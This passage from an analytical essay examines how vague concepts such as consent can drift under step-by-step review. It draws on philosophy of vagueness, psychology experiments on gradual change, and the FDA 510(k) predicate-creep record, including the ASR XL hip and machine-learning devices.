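Fine objects on logical grounds to theories that extend ordinary truth tables in this way. If "she is free to refuse" is 0.5 true, the usual rules make "she is free to refuse and she is not" 0.5 true too, although it looks plainly false. Dorothy Edgington's degree theory avoids this problem because the truth of a compound statement does not depend only on the truth of its parts.

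Wright's objection is more practical. Even if a word applies to a case only to some degree, a speaker must either apply it or withhold it. A reviewer likewise has to know when approval is justified on balance, and "justified on balance" seems to be as tolerant as the original word. She can use degrees to measure how far the concept has moved, but she still needs a cut-off.

### A boundary that moves with the judge

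Contextualists think that the standard for applying a vague word shifts as a person works through the series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Kamp introduced this approach by proposing that each "if" premise is true in its own context, made up of the statements accepted so far. Once a reviewer has accepted C3, she judges C4 against a record that includes C3, much as a stored case becomes a precedent. Kamp still treats the general claim that every step is safe as false, because adding it to the record makes the record inconsistent.

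Delia Graff Fara, who is also an epistemicist, explains the shift by the effort of drawing a distinction. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard has little reason to distinguish two trees of nearly the same height, especially while she is considering both. The boundary is therefore never between the two cases she is looking at. If Fara is right, previous-step review creates the conditions in which a reviewer will treat two cases alike. Stewart Shapiro combines a moving boundary with a variant of supervaluationist logic.

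Diana Raffman's 1994 account distinguishes judging two neighbouring cases together from judging each alone. People give neighbours the same verdict when they consider them as a pair, and they mistake this for the stronger claim that neighbours always get the same verdict. A person going through the series does switch at some point, and experiments have examined how. Raffman hypothesises that the person then also becomes inclined to reverse their verdicts on several of the cases just before, so they never separate two neighbours by a single standard. This reversal does no harm in conversation, but a reviewer who stops at $30 and now regrets approving $29 can't undo what the company has already done with people's data.

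Jason Stanley objected to one version of contextualism, arguing that some sentences don't allow a word's meaning to shift partway through. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", "now" has to mean the same time for both. If "consent" worked like "now", its meaning would have to stay fixed throughout "if C1 is consent then C2 is too, and if C2 is, then C3 is". Raffman replied that vague words work differently from "now", since we can say "that elephant is big, and so is that flea" and use a different standard for each. Other critics say that her account explains only the psychology of someone going through the series, not what is wrong with the argument. That criticism matters less for oversight, where the reviewer is the person going through the series.

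### Drawing a line anyway

A few philosophers accept the argument and conclude that there are no heaps. By the same reasoning, nobody ever consents, even in C0, so this view doesn't help a company decide whose data it may use. On the other theories, at least one step is not entirely sound, but when the steps are small, a reviewer can't find the fault by examining one pair at a time.

She should first check whether vagueness is the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, most borderline cases are unsettled only relative to a particular method of settling them. If the records don't show whether a person received a notice, the company can ask them, but no such enquiry will establish the exact charge at which refusal stops being free.

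For that she has to draw a line. She needs one because C0 is consent and C4 is not, and she can be surer of both verdicts than of the claim that a small difference never matters. She needs less justification for exactly where she puts it. Suppose she sets the limit at $20 and the company asks for $20.01. She can admit that the extra cent makes no difference to anyone's freedom and still refuse, because the company could make the same request with equal force at $20.02 and at every later step up to $1,000. She has good grounds for rejecting a policy of always giving way, even if she has none for refusing that particular cent.

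Raffman's later work supports this. She argues that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within one context. Going down a list of ballerinas' ages from 60 to 20, a competent speaker may stop calling them old at 33, 32 or 31½. The choice is arbitrary, and none of these stopping places is a mistake. Similarly, reviewers who stop at $15 and at $25 may both be using "free to refuse" competently, while one who continues to $1,000 is not. An organisation that needs its reviewers to agree has to stipulate a stopping place.

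Wright describes such a stipulation for colours. Somebody arranges samples on a chart from red to orange and picks one near the middle as the last red. Anything that matches it, or matches a sample on its red side, counts as red, and anything else in the chart's range counts as orange. People would rarely need the chart, just as they rarely need a ruler to see that something is less than two feet long. But the phrase "looks as though the chart would call it red" is itself tolerant. A reviewer with a $20 limit can check the amount. When each case instead involves a slightly vaguer question than the last, she has to judge which cases are close enough to the line to need a careful comparison, and that judgement is vague too.

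Any exact limit treats some nearly identical people differently. Wright says that we accept this in voting rules "with a sense of artificiality and absurdity". The consequences of a limit can at least guide where we set it. Égré notes that a program estimating the probability that something belongs to a category still needs a threshold, and that the choice of threshold depends partly on harms and benefits. If using data wrongly is worse than missing a permitted use, the limit belongs close to C0. Allowing no burden on refusal is a natural limit and easy to check, although it would also exclude cases where refusing takes one extra click.

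### Whether any stated meaning can stay fixed

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule supply a more radical argument against even a stipulated line, because somebody has to interpret the words that state it. As Wright explains it, two people can sincerely agree on the wording of a rule and then apply it in incompatible ways. Each can say that the other must be following a different rule. The agreed wording doesn't show who is right, and they have no other means of resolving the dispute. Adding a second rule for interpreting the first doesn't help, because the second needs interpreting as well.

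The slide deck *Neo-Pragmatic Framework* applies this to AI under the name "philosoplasticity", defined as "inevitable semantic drift in recursive self-interpreting systems". The slides add W. V. Quine's thesis that incompatible translations can fit all the same evidence, and conclude that there is no fact about what an AI system's goals mean from one context to another. In a formal version of the claim, whenever a continually self-improving system's capability rises by more than some threshold, its interpretation of an instruction has to change by more than some fixed amount.

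This does not follow from the argument about rules, because a system can keep to one interpretation of an instruction even if the wording allows many. A program that always gives the same verdict on the same case does not drift, even if the wording would have allowed other verdicts. In the formal version, the change is asserted without being derived, and capability plays no part in the argument about rules. Successive versions of a language model may treat "harmful content" differently, but developers retrain models between versions, so reinterpretation need not be the cause.

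Even if every improvement brought a change of at least a fixed size, this would set a minimum on the total amount of change, but not on how far the system ends up from its starting point. A system that alternated between two interpretations would change every time without ever moving further from the first than the distance between the two. The claim also undermines itself, because if there is no fact about what an instruction means, there is no original meaning for the system to drift away from.

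Wittgenstein himself, however, argues in the *Philosophical Investigations* that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. Wright likewise observes that people largely agree on colours, even though he thinks the rules for colour words are incoherent. Shared practice can keep a meaning stable even when the wording doesn't. An AI system may only partly share that practice, especially if people review few of its decisions.

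The weaker claim that wording alone can neither prevent nor reveal drift still holds. The instruction to use personal data only with consent reads the same for a system that accepts only C0 as for one that accepts C4. A reviewer can tell the two systems apart only by looking at their verdicts on particular cases.

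## Experiments on people who judge gradual change

Theories of vagueness don't predict how far a real reviewer would follow a series of small steps. The experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) come closest to testing this. The two researchers reported that people accept inflated claims more readily when the inflation grows slowly than when it appears all at once. Bazerman has since disowned the paper's claims, so its figures don't establish the effect.

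### Pennies in a jar

In Study 1, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies that always held about $10. Each photograph came with an estimate of the amount, which they could approve or reject. To approve it, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. For half of them, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in round 11. Both groups then saw the same estimates up to round 16.

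In the gradual series, each estimate was close to the one before, but the gap between the estimates and the true amount grew to $4. The estimates passed the 10% limit in round 4, at $11.21. Participants could see the jar every time, so they did not need to compare each estimate with the last. They had also started with three practice jars whose contents they knew, and could use these as anchor examples. The experiment therefore tested whether people use something like previous-step review even when they have the means to do better.

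| Study | People | How approvers earned money | Approval of $14 estimates after a gradual rise | Approval after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of each approved estimate, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

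The payoffs in Study 1 gave people a reason to approve estimates they didn't believe. An approver earned 4% of any estimate she approved and nothing if she rejected it. One time in ten, a computer checked the estimate and took $5 from her if she had approved one outside the limit. Approving a $14 estimate she knew was outside the limit therefore earned her 56 cents and cost her an average of 50 cents in penalties, so she still came out slightly ahead. Gino and Bazerman intended this conflict of interest, which resembles that of an auditor whose client pays the fees. The payoffs can't explain the gap between the two groups, because both faced the same ones, but they make an approval weak evidence of what someone believed.

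Study 2 measured belief more directly. After 12 rounds of approving or rejecting estimates, participants made their own estimate of the jar's contents and earned money only if they came within 10%. The average estimate was $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the other. On these figures, the gradual series raised people's own estimates by about 90 cents, far less than the $4 error in the estimates they had been approving. Many of them had apparently relaxed their standard for approving estimates more than they had changed their beliefs about the jar.

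Gino and Bazerman argued that people partly failed to notice the erosion. In Study 3, the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.4). They also produced fewer words such as "fraud" and "cheat" when they completed word fragments afterwards (0.96 per person, compared with 1.34). But someone who had knowingly begun to approve inflated estimates in round 5 would also decide quickly by round 11, so the speed doesn't show that people failed to notice.

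In Study 1, only 26% of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, but 61% approved the one in round 12, which was a cent lower. Approval rose similarly in Studies 2 and 3. Gino and Bazerman suggested that participants might have rewarded small violations or become less sensitive to repeated ones, but neither idea explains why approval rose so suddenly in a group that had seen excessive estimates since round 4. Perhaps participants objected while the estimates kept rising and relaxed once the increases stopped. Their decisions in rounds 4 to 10 would help to settle this, but the published approval rates begin at round 11.

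Even if the results were sound, they would concern a fixed numerical limit, so nobody had to decide what "within 10%" meant. People either misjudged the amount or tolerated exceeding the limit, and neither involves widening a concept.

### A failed replication and missing data

Many Co-Authors is a website where people who published with Francesca Gino report where the data in their joint papers came from. According to its entry for the 2009 paper, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and her co-author, Bazerman, never had the raw data and lacks the data needed to reproduce the results. In a message dated 25 February 2025, Bazerman writes that he took part in a direct replication of a "representative study" from the paper, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

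His message breaks off where the link to the replication should be. It omits which of the four studies the team repeated, how many people took part, and how large a difference it found. Bazerman posted a nearly identical message, with a working link, about a 2010 paper he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu. FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also records a failed replication of that paper. That replication tested a different claim, so its numbers can't replace the missing ones.

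Harvard's findings against Gino are a separate matter. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), the three behavioural scientists behind the blog Data Colada alleged fraud in four papers she had co-authored, which do not include the 2009 paper. A three-member committee at Harvard Business School investigated and produced a report of about 1,300 pages, which a court process later made public. According to Poets&Quants' *Harvard Business School's Damning Unsealed Report On Francesca Gino* (2024), the committee found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that she had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" on all five allegations it examined. Harvard's governing board revoked her tenure in May 2025, as GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino maintains her innocence and has questioned the fairness of the process,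 according to Poets&Quants' *Harvard Strips Tenure From HBS Superstar Prof Francesca Gino* (2025).

These findings do not show that anyone falsified the data on the pennies. But the paper can't support a claim that gradual change gets past reviewers, because nobody outside can check those data, a replication has failed, and one of the two authors has withdrawn his support. One failed replication with no published details also doesn't show that gradual change makes no difference.

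### Gradual steps in people's own misconduct

*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by Welsh and colleagues, reports that a series of gradually worsening indiscretions can make people's own behavior less ethical. The paper's explanation is moral disengagement, in which people convince themselves that their usual standards don't apply.

In four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found the reverse. People were more likely to engage in severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when it followed a minor form of corruption. The payoffs were the same in both cases, and differences in how people evaluated the acts did not explain the result. One possible reason is that a gradual route requires people to act wrongly more than once, and they can stop each time.

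A similar effect could help a reviewer, because every extra step in a chain gives her another opportunity to object. If she had an independent 5% chance of objecting at each step, a chain of 50 steps would pass unchallenged only about 8% of the time. But this assumes that she has some reason to object at random, and that one objection stops the chain for good. The bribery experiments don't test either assumption, because their participants made their own decisions rather than reviewing someone else's.

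### When one accepted case brings in the next

Experiments on categories resemble an extension step more closely. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, told students that Finland protects places with "an unusually high number of large animal species". The government had refused protection to places with 114 and 149 species and granted it to places with 224 and 259. One group then learned that a place with 218 species had also qualified, while the other group learned the same about a place with 194. Both groups had to decide whether a place with 179 qualified.

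None of the 15 students who knew about the place with 218 species accepted the new one, while 11 of the 15 who knew about the place with 194 did. This is roughly what would happen if each student copied the verdict from the most similar earlier case. The nearest refusal is 30 species away from the new place, which makes it closer than the granted case at 218 (39 away) but further than the one at 194 (15 away). All the students could see the original four decisions, so having anchor examples in view did not prevent the shift.

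The students who accepted the new place did not necessarily make a mistake. "Unusually high" has no exact cutoff, so an official decision at 194 gives people some evidence of where the government draws the line. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, describe this kind of boundary change as having a rational basis. The reasoning is weaker if the reviewer decided the intermediate case herself, because her approval of 194 adds no new information about the rule. If she used it to justify 179, she would be treating her own earlier guess as evidence.

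Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, tested whether a closer precedent would change a person's mind. Forty students first decided about the place with 179 species when the nearest granted case had 218, and only a minority accepted it. They then learned that a place with 194 had also qualified, and when they decided again, half accepted it. Everyone who had said yes the first time said yes again, so people were not just switching answers because the question was repeated.

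A further experiment used crimes instead of numbers. On an invented island, burglary and arson were in a lower category, which carried less than 20 years in prison, and manslaughter, rape and murder were in a higher one, which carried 20 years or more. One group of students learned that the islanders had put assault with a knife in the lower category, and another group learned the same about unarmed assault. All 52 students then rated, from 0 to 10, whether assault with a gun belonged there too. The average rating was 5.2 after the knife case and 3.8 after the unarmed one, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation.

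That is a moderate effect, and an average of 5.2 means that the students were on the whole undecided about the gun. The order of the tasks may also have enlarged the effect. Before making this decision, every student had rated an argument that a low sentence for the first crime would lead to a low sentence for assault with a gun, which drew attention to the similarity between the two crimes.

Corner's explanation resembles case-based reasoning, in that each accepted case becomes a point of comparison for later ones. He also mentions an older theory of persuasion, with a less worrying implication, in which people see positions close to their own as closer than they are and distant ones as more distant. Small steps would then be easy to accept, but a reviewer who compared the latest case with where she started would overestimate the difference.

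People can also think ahead when asked to. In another experiment in the 2006 paper, 60 students rated slippery slope arguments on subjects such as identity cards and euthanasia. They found an argument more convincing when the feared outcome was worse or more likely to follow from the first step. In the study about Finland, students found the warning more convincing when the first place had 194 species than when it had 218, with average ratings of 4.0 and 2.6 out of 10. They seemed to recognise which extension was likely to lead to another. Previous-step review doesn't use this ability, because reviewers aren't asked where a step might lead.

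These experiments are fairly good evidence for one link of a chain, though the samples were small and all the participants were psychology students or other undergraduates at one university. They don't show what happens over many links. The forty students who decided twice saw the precedents move from 218 to 194, but they did not use their own verdict on 179 as the basis for the next case.

### Colours judged one step at a time

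Experiments on colour use a much longer series. If people tend to repeat their previous judgement, someone moving from green towards blue should still say "green" at some shades that someone moving from blue towards green calls "blue". Psychologists call this persistence *hysteresis*. Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley looked for it in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013) by asking people to name coloured squares that ran from green to blue or from yellow to orange.

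When coloured squares changed gradually between green and blue, people switched colour names early instead of holding on to the first one. They tended to call the same borderline square blue if they had started from green, and green if they had started from blue. This happened both when they chose between two colour names and when they said yes or no to a single name. It did not happen when they matched colours without naming them, which suggests that the order of the squares affected how people used the words more than how the colours looked.

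Diana Raffman hypothesizes that people who switch verdicts also become inclined to reverse several of their recent ones. In experiments she describes in her book *Unruly Words* (2014), people who had switched from one colour word to another and then went back along the series kept using the new word for some patches they had previously given the old one. The two findings are compatible because they concern different moments in the series. People may leave their first category early and then be slow to return to it.

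The early switch is encouraging for reviewers because it suggests that people who judge cases in order do not simply repeat their last verdict. But a reviewer would need a firm idea of the starting category. Everyone in these experiments already knew what green looks like, and that memory worked as an anchor example even when no sample of green was on the screen. Fewer people have an equally firm idea of what freely given consent looks like. The colour series also ended in a competing category, whereas a chain of extensions may move further from the first category without reaching an obvious second one.

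Separate research on vision has tested whether people notice a gradual change at all. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change Blindness in the Absence of a Visual Disruption*, showed people photographs in which something changed slowly over 12 seconds. People often missed the change even though they were looking for it and would easily have seen it if it had been sudden. Gino and Bazerman cited work by Daniel Simons as a model for their hypothesis, but the analogy is loose, because a person watching a photograph has to remember how it looked a few seconds ago, while a reviewer can often look up the earlier case.

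### Concepts that widen when clear cases become rare

A reviewer's concept can also shift without any case serving as a precedent for the next. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very blue to very purple, and asked whether each was blue. The share of blue dots stayed at half for some people and fell to 6% after the early trials for others. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

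The shift occurred even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, and even when they told people to stay consistent and offered them money for doing so. A sudden drop in the number of blue dots had a similar effect to a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, people counted fewer shades as blue.

The researchers found the same pattern with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the study most like institutional review, people read proposals for scientific research and decided whether to approve them. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject proposals they had earlier considered acceptable.

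The reviewers in these experiments became stricter, but in the consent example the danger is that they become more lenient. The direction depends on which cases become rare. If a company stops its worst practices, a reviewer who looks for misuse may start to object to minor problems. If the company instead gradually stops asking people specific questions, cases like C0 become rare in her queue, and the same effect would lead her to count weaker cases as consent, even if she never compared a case with the one before. This could add to the drift that comes from precedent, although nobody in these experiments judged a chain of gradual extensions.

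Later work narrows the claim. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, found that the effect reversed when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. They became less willing to call a dot blue when blue was rare. This fits older research on visual search, which found that people tend to miss rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. Levari (2022), in *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, argued that the original results follow from a familiar tendency to judge an item by where it falls within the range of things seen recently and by how it ranks among them. On this view, the shift depends on the mix of cases, so it need not occur every time a category becomes rare.

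Feedback is important, but it is hard to give to reviewers of vague concepts. An experimenter can tell people at once whether they judged a dot's colour correctly, because colour can be measured. A reviewer who has just approved a borderline case of consent can be told the same only if somebody has already decided the correct answer.

### Students in a laboratory and professional reviewers

Together with the weakness of the jar study, these results suggest that a reviewer's verdict depends on the other cases she has in mind, but not always in the same direction. In the category experiments, a close precedent drew students toward acceptance, whereas in the colour experiments, a long ordered series made people abandon their starting category early. This may be because the students who read about Finland received official decisions about where an unfamiliar line lay, while people naming colours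 already knew both categories and received no rulings.

Unlike both groups, professional reviewers know their subject, may have to give written reasons, and often remember hundreds of cases. That experience could help them keep to the original concept. But it could also give them many more borderline precedents, especially if they joined the organisation after the drift began and learned the concept from recent decisions. An experiment that recruits students for an hour can't show which effect would be stronger.

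In the laboratory, one person usually sees the whole series in a single sitting, while in an institution a chain may take years and pass through many people, so that nobody who approves the last step was present for the first. Those reviewers can't rely on memory to preserve the original concept, though they might be able to use written records. Institutions also have appeals, outside critics and people who suffer when a rule becomes too loose, none of which these experiments include. But an institution may treat its own past decisions as binding, which gives a precedent more force than a similar case in a student's booklet.

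A more direct experiment would divide professional reviewers into three groups. The first would judge each case in a chain while seeing only the case accepted just before it. The second would judge the same chain but also see the original examples. The third would judge the final case without seeing the earlier ones. Comparing the first and third groups' verdicts on the final case would measure how much the chain changed them, and the second group's verdicts would show whether the original examples reduced that change. The jar and category experiments could not separate these effects because participants always had the jar or the original decisions in view.

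## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

US medical device law has produced a longer record of chained decisions than a laboratory experiment could. Since 1976, companies have been able to bring a new device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Once the FDA clears the new device, another company can use it as a predicate. A reviewer who clears a device late in the chain may never look at the first one.

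### How a device gets clearance

The law sorts devices into three classes, broadly by risk. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Class III contains high-risk and novel devices, most of which need *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to show directly, usually with a clinical trial, that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices take the *510(k) pathway*, named after a section of the statute, in which the maker compares the device with an earlier one, called the predicate. About 98% of the devices that need review take this route, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014). It is much quicker than premarket approval and needs less evidence. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, put the average 510(k) review in 2006 at 54 days, against 283 for premarket approval, and only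 10 to 15% of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data.

To be cleared, a device must have the same intended use as an earlier device, called its predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, there must be evidence that it is as safe and effective, and it must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Reviewers have considerable room for judgement in deciding whether two uses are "the same" and whether a question is "different".

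Until 1990, a company had to trace its device back to one sold before the 1976 law, if necessary through a chain of clearances. Congress then dropped this requirement, which in effect let companies use any cleared device as a new reference point. The old rule was a weak safeguard anyway, because a company could trace its device to an original one without comparing the two directly. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, describe how companies learned that they were more likely to succeed if they chose predicates with similar uses and technology, so comparisons with pre-1976 devices became unusual. Shapiro found a median predicate age of 53 months in a sample of 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014.

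Unlike pure previous-step review, the pathway lets the company choose almost any device cleared since 1976 as its predicate, not only the latest. The company can search the whole record for the nearest accepted case, which gives it more freedom than the extender had in the earlier calculations. But the pathway also lets reviewers demand laboratory, animal or clinical data and ask about problems that came to light after earlier devices went on sale.

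The safety part of the test also has an advantage over a test of similarity, because "at least as safe as" is transitive. If every device in a chain were at least as safe as its predicate, the last would be at least as safe as the first, however little they had in common. But tests can miss small losses. If each comparison could miss a 2% fall in how often a device works, ten comparisons could miss a total fall of 18%. And if the first device was unsafe, being at least as safe as that device would not show that the last one is safe.

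### From a drug screen to a cancer test

*Predicate creep* occurs when repeated clearances lead to a device quite unlike the original predicate. Hines and colleagues, who worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, illustrate it with three diagnostic products. The FDA cleared the third by comparison with the second, and the second by comparison with the first.

| Year cleared | Product | Purpose |
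|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Remedi HS Drug Profiling System | Tests for illicit drugs |
| 2005 | BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software | Helps diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching a patient's blood test results to a database |
| 2008 | Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test | Compares the RNA pattern of a tumour of unknown origin with those of 15 common tumours |

All three devices use a computer program to compare a sample with a database. Described that generally, their use never changed. But a reviewer who asked what would happen to a patient after a wrong result would have found that the consequences differed greatly among the three.

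The chain does not resemble the paradox of the heap, because it has only two steps and neither is small. It ended at a device very different from the first because the comparison relied on one shared feature and ignored the others. Hines and colleagues do not report that the tumour test worked badly, so their example shows how much a cleared device can differ from the earlier one, but not that anyone was harmed.

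Requiring the *same* intended use does not prevent this drift, because somebody has to decide how broadly to describe the use, and the description can change from one comparison to the next. If the description stayed fixed, a chain could never leave its original use, since sameness is transitive.

The FDA sometimes describes a device's use narrowly. Cytori Therapeutics sought clearance for devices that extract stem cells from fat by comparing them with devices already cleared for blood and bone marrow. The company described the use as deriving cells from tissue, but the FDA specified the type of tissue and refused clearance. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013, requiring only that the decision be reasonable and reasonably explained. The FDA can therefore stop a chain, but it has a lot of freedom in deciding when to do so.

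In December 2008, the FDA cleared the Menaflex, a collagen implant that replaces damaged cartilage in the knee, as a surgical mesh. The manufacturer, ReGen, had applied for clearance in that category after a trial found no benefit on any of the three main clinical outcomes. The FDA defines surgical mesh to include screens implanted to reinforce weak soft tissue or bone, and the earlier devices ReGen cited for comparison included hernia meshes. An FDA reviewer pointed out that surgeons did not implant any of the earlier devices in a weight-bearing joint or use them to help cartilage regrow. The agency refused clearance twice before granting it on the third attempt. In September 2009, it published a preliminary report criticising its own handling of the case, including how it had given in to pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

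The surgical mesh case is the device case closest to the widening of a concept, because the term "surgical mesh" came to cover a new kind of implant while its definition stayed the same. It also shows that applicants have an advantage over reviewers, since a company can apply again after a refusal and a single clearance creates a precedent that later applicants can use.

Other large steps have failed. Neuronetics sought clearance for a device that treats depression with a magnetic field. Its named predicate was electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. The FDA decided that the two were not substantially equivalent. The device later reached the market through the *de novo* process, which lets companies seek clearance for novel devices without a predicate. A device cleared this way can become a predicate, so a refusal can lead to a new chain.

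### A hip with 95 ancestors

The best-known case is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy with a metal ball and a metal socket. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) report in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* that the FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of these hips needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

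Ardaugh and colleagues traced the hip implant's ancestry back more than five decades and found 95 different devices, including 52 versions of the socket component. A company can cite several predicates at once, so these devices form a branching tree rather than a single line of 95 steps, and their number doesn't measure how far the hip had moved from its origins.

DePuy also matched different features of the hip to different earlier devices, which Ardaugh and colleagues call a *split predicate*. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) lists the features as the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large femoral head. No earlier device had combined all three.

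Split predicates allow drift without a long chain. Suppose three accepted devices each have one unusual feature, and a new device has all three. The new device differs from each of the others in two features, yet a reviewer who checks one feature at a time will find a precedent for every feature without learning how they behave together. A company can still combine technology from several devices, but according to Shapiro, it can't take its intended use from one device and its technology from another, because the comparison with each predicate must now meet the whole legal definition.

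Comparing the ASR XL with its oldest ancestors would not have made it safe. Its clearance ultimately rested on three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their manufacturers had stopped making them long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hips. They remained acceptable as ancestors because the law excludes a predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, so a manufacturer's own decision to withdraw a device doesn't exclude it. Poor anchor examples were therefore part of the problem, and a limit on drift would not have fixed that.

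Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, was among those who wanted to close this loophole. In February 2012 he explained that the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. Congress passed a device law later that year that made it easier for the FDA to move a whole type of device into a stricter class, though RAPS noted that the law dealt with the problem less directly than some advocates had wanted. In 2014 the agency proposed reclassifying surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, which would require makers of meshes already on sale to apply for premarket approval.

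Shapiro objects that metal-on-metal hips provide little evidence about the ordinary 510(k) pathway. They were class III devices, which Congress had always meant to go through premarket approval, but the FDA had not finished moving such devices to that process. This is a fair point about the hip, though a company could use several predicates for a class II device too. Stricter review would not necessarily have meant a randomised trial, as Redberg acknowledged in a statement from UCSF (2013). She and her co-authors still think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the high rate of repeat surgery showed up in Australian registry data after nine months.

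### Measuring drift in a family tree

A 510(k) summary names only the device's immediate predicates, so measuring displacement requires reconstructing the earlier steps. Comparing the technical details of dozens of ancestors is slow, and those details are often not public. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) proposes a shortcut based on the three-letter product codes that the FDA uses to group devices with the same intended use and technology. If a device has a different code from its predicate, its intended use or technology has probably changed.

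They tested the method on the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. Its family tree contained 50 devices with 15 product codes. The most common code, for computer-controlled surgical instruments, covered 17 devices. Other codes covered laparoscopes, tools that freeze tissue, ultrasonic instruments and an operating table. Five branches, each dominated by one or two codes, led into the robotic systems at the centre. The robot's ancestry therefore looks more like a merger of several established technologies than a chain of small changes.

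Product codes are easy to check, but they are a rough guide to changes in technology. One pair of forceps in the tree has the code for a syringe that inflates balloons, which looks more like a clerical oddity than a change of technology. One da Vinci system from April 2005 has the code for gynaecological laparoscopes, while other versions from the same spring have the robotic code. Counting codes also misses any drift within a single code. A tree with 15 codes gives a reviewer reason to look more closely, but the number doesn't measure how much the devices changed.

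In *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, Pai (2021) traced the ancestors of the 2,721 devices in his dataset that the FDA cleared in 2020. He used the wording of the public summaries to calculate how closely each device's description and stated use matched those of its predicates, the earlier devices it was compared with. The average similarity had changed little since 2003. This suggests that reviewers have applied a steady standard to each step, but such a standard does not by itself limit how far devices can drift from their early ancestors over many steps.

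Pai also followed one family in detail, the machines that deliver nitric oxide to patients. Every machine then on the market descended from a device that was recalled for design flaws. The similarity between one early machine and its 11 direct descendants ranged from 0.83 down to 0.08, where 1 means identical. Part of the apparent jump in the step that scored 0.08 may come from differences in how the summaries were written.

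### Machine-learning devices

The same pathway now handles most medical AI. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 machine learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 (94.6%) came through the 510(k) pathway and the rest through the de novo process. The companies cited 141 distinct primary predicates, of which 137 had themselves come through 510(k).

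In the sample studied by Almarie and colleagues, the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, about half the median age in Shapiro's sample. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Shapiro counted every predicate that a company cited, while Almarie and colleagues counted only the main one. But if a typical step takes 2.2 years, a chain can include four or five steps in a decade. If reviewers tolerate the same amount of change at each step, a family of devices with shorter steps can drift faster. A rule against old predicates would therefore not limit total drift, because companies would have to use newer predicates, which could themselves have drifted.

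Of the 141 distinct predicates, 50 were not machine-learning devices. In those cases, the FDA accepted a learned model as substantially equivalent to a conventional system. That can be reasonable if both do the same job and the company tests the result. But a learned model can fail in ways a conventional system doesn't, for example by performing worse on patients who were rare in its training data. Outsiders often can't check for this, because only 15.5% of the public summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. Only 29.2% reported both sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of ill and healthy people, respectively, that a test classifies correctly.

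Some changes happen without a new comparison. Of the 168 devices, 28 had pre-approved plans for later changes to the algorithm. Almarie and colleagues also cite a review that found nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised with capabilities beyond their cleared uses. In such cases, marketing expands the use without any comparison by a 510(k) reviewer.

### The case for comparison

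Shapiro, a lawyer in private practice, compares the pathway to the common law, in which courts build on earlier decisions. Companies can look up past clearances and predict what evidence the FDA will want. Reviewers can concentrate on what is new about a device, without re-examining features they already understand. He also says reviewers do more than check for resemblance. When a device's technology differs from that of the earlier device, the FDA typically wants performance data, such as tests of strength, wear or electrical safety, and some submissions run to thousands of pages.

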